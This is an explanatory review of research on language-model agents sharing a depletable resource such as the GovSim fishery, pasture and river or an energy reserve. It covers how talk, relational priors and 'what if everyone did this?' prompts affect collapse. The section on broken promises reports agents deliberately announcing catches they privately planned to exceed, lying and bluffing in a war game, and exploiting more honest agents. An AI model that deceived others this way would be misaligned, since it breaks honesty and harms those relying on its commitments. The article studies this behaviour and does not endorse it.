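# Institutions that rescue cooperation among language-model agents sharing a depletable resource

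## How does the shared-resource game work, and how do agents fare without rules?

A common-pool resource is one that many people can use, but whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Common examples are fisheries, grazing land, aquifers and rivers. It is difficult to keep users out, and the stock regrows only if they leave enough of it behind. Economists have studied such resources since the 1950s because users can collectively ruin a resource even when each acts sensibly for themselves. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as "the tragedy of the commons". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that ruin is not inevitable, since many communities have sustained fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations with rules they made and policed themselves.

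Since 2024, researchers have tested language-model agents on the same problem. Each agent is a program that describes a situation to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), asks it for a decision, carries out that decision and reports the result back. The interest is partly practical. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) names computing capacity and energy reserves as resources that groups of working agents might come to share. Most of the evidence so far comes from small simulations, many of them built on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a testbed introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024).

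Groups of agents in these simulations often destroy the resource, and researchers have tried to prevent this by adding institutions. An institution is a rule or procedure added to the game that changes what agents know, say, decide together or suffer for overuse. Examples include a vote on a catch limit, a fine, an elected leader and a monthly meeting. The growth rate of the fish is not an institution because it is part of the simulated environment and agents cannot change it by voting. GovSim's standard version already contains two institutions, since a moderator publishes every catch and the agents may discuss it. "Without rules" therefore means without limits, penalties or offices. Some later studies also remove the discussion, so their scores are not directly comparable.

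### Commons and public goods games

Much research on cooperation uses a different game, the public goods game, in which players pay into a shared fund. Each player receives some money every round and decides how much of it to pay in. The experimenter multiplies the fund and splits it equally among all players, including those who paid nothing. Suppose there are five players and the fund doubles. One coin paid in becomes two, and each player gets 0.4 of a coin from it. The group is one coin better off but the payer is 0.6 of a coin worse off, so a selfish player pays nothing and still collects a share of what the others pay in.

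Players in a public goods game face much the same temptation as a fisherman, but they deplete nothing. Every round starts with fresh money, so a group that contributes nothing in March loses only March's gains and can still contribute everything in April. In a lake, overfishing in March leaves fewer fish in April, and past a certain point there is no April catch. Results from public goods games therefore carry over to a commons only by analogy. The literature does not always separate the two. Piatti and colleagues describe their own scenarios as a type of public goods game, although every unit an agent takes in them shrinks the stock.

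### One month in GovSim

In GovSim's main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. In the standard runs, the same language model plays all five agents, each with its own memory. The instructions explain how the fish multiply, give the price of fish as $1,000 a ton, and ask each agent to optimise its income "in the long run over many months". They give no end date, although the simulation stops after twelve months. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to avoid pushing the agents toward either greed or cooperation. Each month has five steps.

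1. Each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, without knowing what the others will name. If the lake holds enough, all of them get what they asked for. If it does not, the program hands out the fish ton by ton, each time to a randomly chosen agent that still wants more, until the lake is empty.
2. The agents meet, and a moderator in the role of mayor reads out what each of them caught. The experimenters can switch this step off, which leaves agents free to lie about their catches.
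3. The agents talk in ordinary language for as long as they like. They can propose limits, complain or make promises, but nothing said binds anyone. Afterwards each agent writes down what it wants to remember for its planning.
4. The fish that remain double in number, up to the ceiling of 100 tons.
5. If the stock has fallen below 5 tons, the resource has collapsed. Nobody can catch anything more and the run is over.

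Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic with a different story. In the pasture scenario, the agents are shepherds with 100 hectares of grass, and each flock they send out eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of goods spoils 1% of the clean water. The grass and the clean water double just as the fish do.

### The sustainability threshold and the other measures

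The sustainability threshold is the most the group can take in one month without leaving a smaller stock for the next. The stock left after each harvest doubles, so the group can take up to half of what is in the lake. At 100 tons the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. At 40 tons it is 20, and a group that takes exactly 20 each month keeps the lake at 40. A depleted lake recovers only if the group takes less than the threshold.

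*Cooperate or Collapse* is inconsistent about whether the threshold is the group's total or one agent's share. The paper's formula gives the total. In one experiment, however, the researchers add a sentence to the agents' memory warning that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than the threshold. The pasture and pollution versions of this warning use the number 10, which is one agent's share. The fishery version has only a placeholder, which the paper equates with the formula's total. But agents very probably receive the share there too, because the warning makes sense only with that number. Five agents taking 50 tons each would need 250 tons from a lake of 100. Agents who receive the share no longer have to divide the threshold by five themselves.

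Survival time is the number of rounds the resource lasts, and survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts to the end. Total gain is what one agent collects over a run. A group that takes 50 tons a month for twelve months collects 600 tons, or 120 per agent. Efficiency is the group's actual catch as a percentage of that 600. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so 100% means all five agents caught the same amount. A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons, which gives a total gain of 20 tons per agent and an efficiency of 16.7%. These two figures recur often in the results and indicate immediate collapse.

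### Why taking more pays

If each of the five agents takes 10 tons of fish from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 tons double and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 12, the first month leaves 40 tons, which become 80. The second leaves 20, which become 40. In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons but receive only the last 40, which empties the lake. By then each agent has caught an average of 32 tons, compared with 120 over a year at 10 tons a month.

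An agent can profit by taking more than 10 tons, even though the group loses more than the agent gains, because all five share the loss. Suppose four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 11. That leaves 49 tons instead of 50, so the next month opens with 98, and the group has to catch 48 tons instead of 50 to bring the lake back to 100. If the five share that 2-ton loss equally, each loses 0.4 tons, which leaves the fifth agent 0.6 tons ahead. But if all five take 11 tons, each gains 1 ton and then loses 2.

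This calculation assumes that the group repairs the damage. If everyone goes back to 10 tons a month instead, the shortfall doubles each month. The lake opens the following months at 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the group empties it in the seventh month. Taking one extra ton once therefore cuts the taker's own catch for the year from 120 tons to about 68. So the best choice depends on what an agent expects of the others. Overuse is the better choice if they will cut back to make up for it. Restraint saves little if they are about to take the fish themselves. It is the better choice if they will keep to their share but won't cut back to offset anyone's excess, and many institutions are attempts to make agents expect this.

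Agents can sustain the fishery under its rules. In *Kant-Q* (2026), simple learning programs without a language model trained on a version of the same lake with eight permitted catch sizes. After training, they sustained the fish stock for all twelve months. Programs that could choose different catches took an average of 113 tons each, shared rather unequally, while a method that learns one common action for all five agents reached the full 120 tons each. These programs had played the game many times before the test, whereas a language model in GovSim has only the written instructions and its memories of the current run.

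GovSim's over-usage score is a less reliable guide than survival or total gain, and the 12-ton example shows one reason. The score is the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold, but the paper's formula uses the threshold for the whole group. An agent therefore counts as overusing only if it alone takes more than all five agents together should. When each agent takes 12 tons, the lake collapses with an over-usage score of zero. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran newer models in a later version of the fishery, found that the individual measure almost never registered overuse, and instead counted the rounds in which the group's total catch was too high. The values published in 2024 also do not fit the formula. When five agents play for a single month, a run's score can only be a multiple of 20%,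 yet one model whose runs always collapsed in the first month has a score of 35.7% with no variation between runs.

### The 2024 baseline

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, with discussion allowed and the model's randomness set to its minimum. They mention fifteen models, but their detailed results list sixteen. The table includes all sixteen.

| Model | Runs survived, of 15 | Fishery, of 5 | Pasture, of 5 | Pollution, of 5 | Mean survival time (months) | Mean gain per agent (tons or equivalent, of 120) |
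|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 (53.3%) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 (46.7%) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 (40.0%) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 (20.0%) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 (6.7%) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen-72B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 24.0 |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 20.3 |
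| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| Claude-3 Haiku, Mistral-7B, Llama-3 (8B and 70B), Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

Seven of the sixteen models emptied the resource in the first month of every run, and four more lasted less than two months on average. No model preserved all three resources every time. Catches in the failed runs were often nearly equal (Claude-3 Haiku scored 91% on equality), which suggests that collapse usually came from all the agents taking too much at once, rather than from one agent doing so while the others held back.

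Survival alone does not show that agents managed the fishery well. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both kept it going in all five runs, but GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 109 tons each, while GPT-4o's caught only 71 because they left fish they could safely have taken.

The differences between scenarios are harder to explain, because the arithmetic is the same in all three. Claude-3 Opus saved the pasture in four of five runs but never saved the river. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every fishery run but in no pasture run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to track only one quantity, rather than two, such as sheep and grass. That does not fit Claude-3 Opus, which did better with sheep than with fish. Some of this may be chance, since each model had only five runs per scenario, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's average survival time runs from about 7 to 11.5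 months. The broad ranking has held up, however. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, 2025) also found that large models could sustain the resource unaided and smaller ones could not.

To find out why so many groups failed, Piatti and colleagues gave the models four written tests of 150 problems each. The first asked about the mechanics of the simulation. The second asked for a sustainable catch, with no group to consult. The third and fourth asked for the sustainability threshold; one supplied the assumption that everyone harvests equally, and the other left the model to form its own belief about the other agents. On the second test, no model gave a sustainable answer more than about 30% of the time. Scores on that test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models, and scores on the other three for between 69% and 82%. The researchers conclude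 that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their own harvests. That is plausible, but stronger models tend to do better on all such tests, so the correlation does not show that the failures came from lacking this particular skill.

### How newer models do

The models in the table are history, and the 2024 scores say little about what current systems can do. More recent GovSim scores exist, though differences in the set-up prevent a direct comparison. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model released in February 2026, through fifty games in each scenario with no discussion. Their plainest prompt asks an agent to reason about what it observes and then take the most useful action. With it, the fishery lasted 46.5% of the twelve rounds on average, or between five and six months. The pasture lasted 21.3% of them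 and the river 11.7%, which is less than a month and a half. (The paper uses the word "survival" for this share of rounds, so it is not a survival rate in the sense defined above.)

The same study tried three prompts that made each agent predict the others' actions before acting. Two of them lengthened the life of the fishery, to 63% and 81% of the rounds. The third shortened it to 29%, and with that prompt the river collapsed in the first month of every game. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first, which is the same trap that the extra-ton arithmetic creates. The researchers' own prompt has each agent work out whether the pool is something to be divided and then take its part. With that prompt, the same model made the resource last 85% of the rounds on average across the three scenarios.

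When agents are allowed to talk, newer models do better than older ones, though still far from perfectly. In the version of Rehm's fishery without governance, each agent must cover a need of seven tons a round or drop out. The lake lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of forty runs with eight models.

The energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which does not use GovSim, is the most detailed look at recent models without any institutions. Four copies of one model play "prosumers", who both produce and consume electricity and share an energy reserve. By day each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours, which it can keep in its own battery or give to the reserve. At night it needs 10, so the four together normally fall 11 kilowatt-hours short each round. Each agent can first switch off some of its flexible demand. It then uses its battery and can request the rest from the reserve.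 If the reserve runs short, each agent gets the same fraction of its request, and the public grid supplies the remainder.

The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and regrows somewhat like a fish population, fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty or full. GovSim's lake also regrows most when half full, since 50 remaining tons add another 50, while 80 can add only 20. The researchers varied only the speed of regrowth, so that peak replenishment was above, equal to, or below the agents' combined shortfall. When peak replenishment is below the shortfall, the agents can preserve the reserve only by giving something up, for example by switching off flexible demand or contributing more during the day.

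The agents were told to maintain their own electricity supply for as long as the run lasted. They were also told that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but they were not asked to protect the reserve. They could not talk or see what the others had drawn, and they did not know that a run had 24 rounds. The study includes 180 runs, ten for each of three models in each of six conditions. Its main measure, the reserve gap, is the average proportional shortfall below the half-full level, where replenishment peaks. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below that level and 1 if it is always empty.

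| Model | Peak replenishment 13.75 (ample) | 11.00 (just enough) | 10.00 (scarce) | 9.17 (scarcer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

As soon as demand exceeded what the reserve could replace, all three models overdrew it. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs left the reserve practically empty, on average between the 14th and the 20th round depending on the model. The same agents later had to rely on the grid, taking at least 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the run. The pattern returned when the researchers restored fast regrowth and raised demand to match, so it did not depend on slow regrowth.

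The good scores in the first two columns are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. An agent in this game cannot request more than it still needs that night, whereas a GovSim agent may ask for the entire lake. So when the reserve can replace the group's whole shortfall, agents have little opportunity to overuse it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish players would do if they planned ahead and gave each round slightly less weight than the one before. With a weight of 0.95 per round, the players preserved the reserve even under scarcity. With 0.90, they ran it down, and their reserve gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 were close to Grok-4.3's. This suggests that selfishness alone did not empty the reserve and that the models behaved like impatient players. The researchers do not claim that the models contain any such weight, since poor planning or a misunderstanding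 of how the reserve regrows could produce the same result. The calculation is also approximate because it allows only strategies that apply the same fractions every round.

When the researchers repeated the runs in the scarcest condition with the models set to reason at greater length before each decision, only Gemini improved. Its reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but neither change was statistically significant. These results complicate the 2024 explanation that groups collapse because their members cannot work out the consequences of their actions. That explanation may be right for some models, but GPT and Grok still drained the reserve when they had more room to reason.

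## Does letting the agents talk prevent overuse?

GovSim's agents talk after each harvest. Game theorists call this kind of discussion cheap talk, because sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and binds nobody. According to the theory reviewed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), cheap talk can be worthless, because listeners who expect meaningless messages ignore them, which leaves speakers no reason to be sincere. It can carry information when the speakers' interests overlap enough, and speakers gain credibility by meeting repeatedly and keeping their word. The fishery provides shared interests and repeated meetings to some degree, since all five agents lose if the lake collapses and the same five meet every month.

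Piatti and colleagues reproduce a conversation that shows how talking can help GPT-4 agents limit their catch. The group has just caught 49 tons. John points out that the remaining 51 will grow back to 100 but leave little room to catch more, so he suggests a collective limit. Kate proposes 40 tons a month. Agents that have not done the arithmetic can now use John's, and the group has a shared target. Kate's limit is more cautious than necessary, since the group could take 50 tons a month and catch 120 more tons over a year. Once a limit exists, agents can also confront whoever exceeds it, as they did in another conversation after a greedy newcomer took 40 tons in one month.

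No penalty enforces what the agents agree to, but an agent still has a selfish reason to keep to its limit if it expects the others to keep to theirs and not to take less to make up for its excess. Talking can create that expectation if the agents believe one another.

### Talk and the published catches

Agents can confront an overfisher only if they know what it caught, so part of the benefit of talk in GovSim may come from the published catches, which agents could react to even without talking. Hiding the catches while keeping the discussion would separate the two effects, but Piatti and colleagues report no such experiment. They also do not state whether agents still received the catch report in the experiment without discussion. The moderator reads the report at the start of the discussion, so that experiment may have removed both.

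Some evidence that information matters apart from talk comes from a rather different game. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents build up industry and armies, attack their neighbours if they wished, and draw on a shared biosphere whose exhaustion would end the game for everyone. The researchers falsely told the agents that green energy restores the biosphere, when it only slows the loss. Agents depleted the biosphere less when they could see how much of it remained, and also when they had a record of whether their neighbours had acted as they declared. Announcing attacks in advance lowered the risk of extinction but did not stop the fighting. The biosphere never regrows and the agents are at war, so the results apply only loosely to a fishery.

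### GovSim without the discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had preserved the resource in more than 10% of their standard runs: GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B. They compared over-usage scores with and without talk. The table shows their averages. (The paper labels one model "GPT-4" here, but its scores with talk are those of GPT-4-turbo.)

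| Scenario | Model | Survival with talk (months) | Survival without talk (months) | Over-usage with talk | Over-usage without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.4% | 31.7% |
| Fishery | GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| Fishery | Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 18.8% | 38.9% |
| Fishery | Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 28.5% | 25.7% |
| Pasture | GPT-4o | 6.6 | 4.0 | 24.6% | 57.7% |
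| Pasture | GPT-4-turbo | 2.0 | 2.8 | 35.1% | 73.7% |
| Pasture | Claude-3 Opus | 10.2 | 2.3 | 9.9% | 79.2% |
| Pasture | Qwen-110B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 56.6% | 25.3% |
| Pollution | GPT-4o | 9.2 | 2.4 | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Pollution | GPT-4-turbo | 5.8 | 2.8 | 11.4% | 38.0% |
| Pollution | Claude-3 Opus | 1.0 | 3.8 | 34.5% | 51.1% |
| Pollution | Qwen-110B | 3.6 | 3.0 | 55.8% | 53.7% |

Agents overuse the resource more when they can't talk. The paper reports the increase as 22%, or 21% in its introduction, but both figures are percentage points. Averaged over the twelve rows, over-usage nearly doubles, from about 24% to 45%.

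The effect on survival is much weaker and does not establish that talk prevents collapse. The resource lasted 6.8 months on average with talk and 5.9 without. Neither this difference nor the difference in total gain was statistically significant. In five of the twelve rows the resource lasted longer with talk, in five it lasted longer without, and in two it lasted the full year either way.

The over-usage scores from the standard runs, where the agents could talk, may be too low. Part of the gap between them and the scores without talk would then be an artefact. The 35.7% that the formula cannot produce comes from the standard runs and equals 5/14. Some other models that collapsed in the first month scored 2/14, 3/14 and 4/14. The researchers' program therefore seems to have divided the number of excessive catches by something larger than the number of catches, perhaps a count that included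 remarks in the discussion. The scores without talk show no sign of this. For example, GPT-4o's 31.7% in the fishery matches 95 of the 300 catches in five full runs.

Comparing over-usage with and without talk can be misleading. In the river runs with Claude-3 Opus, over-usage was lower with talk (34.5%, compared with 51.1% without), but the river collapsed in the first month of every run with talk and lasted almost four months without it.

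A counting error of this size cannot explain the largest gaps. Even if GPT-4o's true score in the fishery with talk were three times as high, it would be only about 1%, against nearly 32% without talk. Yet the lake survived every run, with or without talk. This is possible if the score counts catches above one agent's equal share. If three agents take 8 tons each and two take 12, two of the five catches are too high, but the total is only 48 tons and the lake refills. The paper's formula uses the whole group's threshold instead, so no score could exceed 20%, because two agents cannot both catch more than half the lake. In this case, talk seems to have evened out the catches rather than kept the lake from collapsing. That fits the only other significant difference in the comparison, which is that equality was about 4 percentage points lower without talk.

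The experiment also does not show whether talk helps weaker models, because it included only those that already had some success. The agents harvest before they first talk, so talk could not have helped the models that always emptied the resource in the first month. A meeting before the first harvest might have helped them, but Piatti and colleagues did not test one. Because the first harvest comes before any talk, talk also cannot have caused the early collapse of Claude-3 Opus's river. The difference there must come from chance or another change in the set-up, such as the wording of the instructions.

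### What the agents talk about

To study the conversations, Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort every remark by the same four models into eight types, which they combined into three groups. "Information" covers sharing facts, identifying problems and proposing solutions. "Negotiation" covers persuading others, seeking consensus and disagreeing. "Relational" covers excusing one's own behaviour and punishing someone else's. One researcher labelled 100 remarks by hand and agreed with GPT-4-turbo on the exact type for 72.

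Negotiation was the largest group, but the paper gives its share as 62% in the introduction and 54% in the main analysis. The detailed results average 62% when each combination of model and scenario counts equally. The lower figure may come from counting every remark equally, which would give longer conversations more weight. The groups are hard to separate anyway, since proposing a quota is offering information, while urging the others to accept it is negotiating.

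Some models negotiated much more than others. About 80% of GPT-4o's remarks were negotiation in all three scenarios. For Qwen-110B, the share was two-thirds in the fishery but only 20% in the pasture and 30% in the river. GPT-4o also preserved the resources more often, though four models are too few to show that negotiating was the reason.

About 1% of remarks were relational, and only some of those were punishment. The agents could not impose penalties, so any punishment was verbal. Agents did express concern about overfishing, but one that had caught more than the rest usually avoided the subject rather than arguing for a larger share. Most conversations produced a limit at or below the sustainability threshold, but Piatti and colleagues do not report how often the agents then kept to it.

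### Friendly and hostile groups

Agents may respond to the same words differently depending on how they regard the speaker. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* by adding a few sentences to the agents' instructions in GovSim's fishery. The sentences described how much the agents liked one another, how much they trusted one another's statements, or how readily they followed one another's proposals. Each relationship had a score of either 1 (most positive) or −1 (most negative). Every agent could still talk to all the others in the same discussion.

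The experiments used groups of three and five agents and four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Each condition had five runs. The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and gives most weight to survival and low over-usage. Among three-agent groups, those with wholly positive relationships scored higher than those with wholly negative ones in ten of twelve comparisons, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. For GPT-4.1, the gap was more than 80 points whichever kind of relationship the sentences described. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B. In one, it scored 21 points lower when its agents readily followed one another than when they resisted, though that difference could be due to chance.

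These results show that hostility does damage, but not that friendliness helps. With positive relationships, GPT-4.1 agents in groups of five did about as well as they did without such sentences, LLaMA often did better, and the other two models sometimes did better and sometimes worse. Even neutral relationships were harmful when the instructions spelled them out, lowering the score in 11 of 12 comparisons in three-agent groups.

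In some five-agent groups, the instructions described only four of the ten possible relationships, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. For LLaMA agents that readily followed one another, the gain over giving no description was 41 points with the chain, 27 with the star and 0.3 with the tree. The researchers report no confidence intervals for these differences, and with five runs per condition, some of the variation may be due to chance.

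It is unclear how much of this works through conversation. In one of the study's examples, agents with partly hostile relationships overfished in the first month, before they had talked.

Shen and colleagues also found that agreement can be a poor guide to good decisions. In a separate experiment, three agents debated questions from a difficult multiple-choice test. When they were instructed to follow one another rather than resist, they reached unanimity in 77% of the cases where they initially disagreed, up from 34%, but the share of those unanimous answers that were correct fell from 67% to 58%. Agents sharing a fishery could likewise agree on a quota that is too high.

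Tuoti's *MASTOC-LLM* (May 2026), a grazing model, could test the effect of messages more directly. Three agents keep cows on a shared pasture and decide each round whether to add a cow, remove one or leave the herd as it is. The experimenter can let them send a short message to their neighbours with each decision, or switch messages off. Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek R1 produced four recurring kinds of collapse, including a "Defection Cascade" and "Overshoot-Panic". The timing of collapse depended partly on whether agents could communicate, but Tuoti gives no figures and does not say whether messages delayed or hastened it.

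### When agents break their word

Two studies from 2026 measured broken promises in a much simpler fishing game. Each agent takes 0 to 5 fish. If the group's total is no more than three fish per agent, or 15 for a group of five, everyone keeps their catch. Otherwise, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing.

Keeping a promise should be easy if all five agents announce 3 fish and believe one another, because nobody can gain by taking a fourth. That would destroy everyone's catch, including their own. Agents are tempted to break their promises when the announced catches add up to less than the lake can sustain. If all five announce 2 fish, one agent can take 5 and the total is still only 13. If two agents do this, the total is 16 and the lake collapses.

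Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a single decision in this game and five others. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. In the five-player fishing game, they tried all 252 combinations of announcements. The models broke their promises in 38% (Qwen3-30B) to 83% (GPT-5-mini) of cases. The average over all six games and group sizes was 56.6%.

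These figures overstate how dishonest the models are, because the researchers chose the promises. Some were foolish to keep, such as a promise to take 5 fish when that would collapse the lake. GPT-5 broke its promise in 78% of the fishing cases, but mostly by taking spare fish without exceeding the limit. DeepSeek-v3.2 broke its promise in 74%, and most of these breaches left neither itself nor the group better off. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to examine the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken promises across the six games. For most of the nine models, the reasoning in most cases showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The models seem to have looked for the best move and ignored the promise.

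In the other study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own promises. Groups of five played the fishing game for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions per model. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a catch in turn, and then chose its real catch after hearing all the announcements. Afterwards everyone saw who had kept their word. The researchers instructed agents to maximise their own payout.

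| Model | Promises broken, all rounds | First round | Tenth round | Mean catch per agent (equal safe share: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 86% | 71% | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 95% | 41% | 1.15 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10% | 31% | 7% | 2.05 |

GPT and Claude agents averaged little more than a third of the fish they could safely have taken. Llama agents mostly kept their promises and did better, but still left about a third of the safe catch in the lake. Most of Claude's broken promises appear to have been deliberate, since in almost nine out of ten its private plan already contained a different catch from the one it then announced. The same was true of just over half of GPT's broken promises. In the rest, GPT changed its mind after the announcements.

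Claude's groups did learn to be more honest, and their average catch rose from zero in the first round to 1.34 fish per agent in the last. But they could learn only because this lake refills completely before every round. In GovSim, a comparable first month would have ended the game. The agents also could not bargain, since each made one announcement per round and could not reply to those who spoke later. The results show that announcing a number may do little by itself to prevent overuse, but they do not measure how agents treat a quota they have negotiated.

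Agents also lied in the war game of Bhandary and colleagues, even when they had no permission to lie. Permission mainly increased bluffs and diversions, in which agents named one target but attacked another or nobody. Showing agents the state of the biosphere reduced both lying and depletion.

Groups that mix models face a further difficulty because only some models treat an announcement as a commitment. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four Llama agents and had it announce first, it caught 3.58 fish per round and the Llama agents caught 2.08 each. The Llama agents did no worse than in all-Llama groups, since Claude took fish that they would have left in the lake. In the reverse arrangement, the single Llama agent caught 1.43 fish and the four Claude agents caught 2.10 each, nearly twice what Claude agents caught among themselves. The fairly reliable Llama agent thus made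 the whole group more productive but received the smallest share of the catch.

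## Does asking "what if everyone did this?" save the resource?

Talking cannot save a group that empties the lake before its first meeting, but changing how the agents reason can help because it takes effect before they fish. The main such change tested in GovSim is universalization, judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it.

Immanuel Kant made a version of this test central to his ethics in 1785. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he does not intend to. If everyone short of money did this, lenders would stop believing such promises. The plan fails Kant's test because it would no longer work if everyone adopted it. In GovSim's simpler version, the only question is whether the result would be bad.

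Asking "what if everyone did this?" suits shared resources because one person's overuse often looks harmless. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh distinguish between the "Nash counterfactual", which is what would happen if I changed my behaviour and nobody else did, and the "Kantian counterfactual", which is what would happen if everyone changed. In GovSim's fishery, the two can favour opposite choices, since one agent may gain from taking an extra ton but all five lose if each takes one.

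Levine and colleagues found in 2020 that universalization, or asking "what if everyone did this?", shapes people's moral judgments in social dilemmas. One of them, Max Kleiman-Weiner, later helped create GovSim. Piatti and colleagues expected the same reasoning to help language models, because a model that would otherwise take as many fish as it can might take fewer if it had to consider what would happen if all five agents did the same.

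### GovSim's sentence and its effect

The researchers add a warning to every agent's memory that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount. This amount is very probably one agent's share of the sustainability threshold, and the program recalculates it as the stock changes. Everything else stays as in the standard runs, including the discussion and the five runs per model and scenario.

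With the sentence, the resource lasted about 4 months longer on average, and each agent collected 29 more units. That is 24% of the possible 120, so efficiency rose by 24 percentage points. All three differences were statistically significant. The averages exclude two combinations of model and scenario in which the resource already lasted the full year without the sentence.

Piatti and colleagues left out Claude-3 Opus because of its cost, which they put at about $20 for a twelve-month run. They probably left out GPT-4 too, which cost even more. The results include a row labelled "GPT-4", but its reported improvements are correct only if the baseline is GPT-4-turbo's, so the row probably belongs to GPT-4-turbo, as in the experiment without discussion. The table below treats it as GPT-4-turbo's and shows how many of the five runs in each scenario lasted all twelve months, without and with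 the sentence.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 → 5 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 5 | 8 → 15 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 1 → 5 | 3 → 15 |
| GPT-4-turbo (labelled "GPT-4") | 5 → 5 | 0 → 2 | 1 → 5 | 6 → 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 10 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0 → 5 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
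| Claude-3 Sonnet | 0 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 |
| Qwen-72B | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Surviving runs rose from 17 to 78 out of 210. (The one success listed for Llama-2-70B is doubtful, because the same row gives a mean survival time of 4.5 months with very little variation.) This is the largest effect of any change to GovSim described so far, but it was uneven. Most of the gains for the weaker models came in the fishery. Llama-3-70B preserved the lake and the river in every run, but its pasture always collapsed in the first month.

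### A moral principle or a supplied number?

To universalize unaided, an agent has to pick a catch, multiply it by five, subtract the result from the stock, double what is left and check whether the lake has shrunk. If it has, the agent tries a smaller catch. GovSim's sentence gives the agent the answer, with no instruction to imagine anything and no statement of what it ought to do. The improvement could therefore come from moral reasoning, or simply from being told how much is safe to take.

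The catches suggest that much of the sentence's effect came from the number it stated. In the fishery, the sentence raised the catch of GPT-4o's overcautious agents from 71 tons each to 117. A figure for the safe catch gives a cautious agent a reason to take more, while asking "what if everyone did this?" gives it a reason to take less but no obvious reason to take more. The GPT-4-turbo agents caught exactly 120 tons each in all five fishery runs, as they would if everyone took the stated 10 tons every month.

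Survival time in GovSim closely tracked how often a model chose a sustainable catch on its own in a written test. That test used the game's own harvest question, with the same rules and a stock of between 10 and 100 units, so the correlation mostly shows that models which fish sustainably in one month also do so over a year. It cannot show whether the other models lack the arithmetic or fail to use it.

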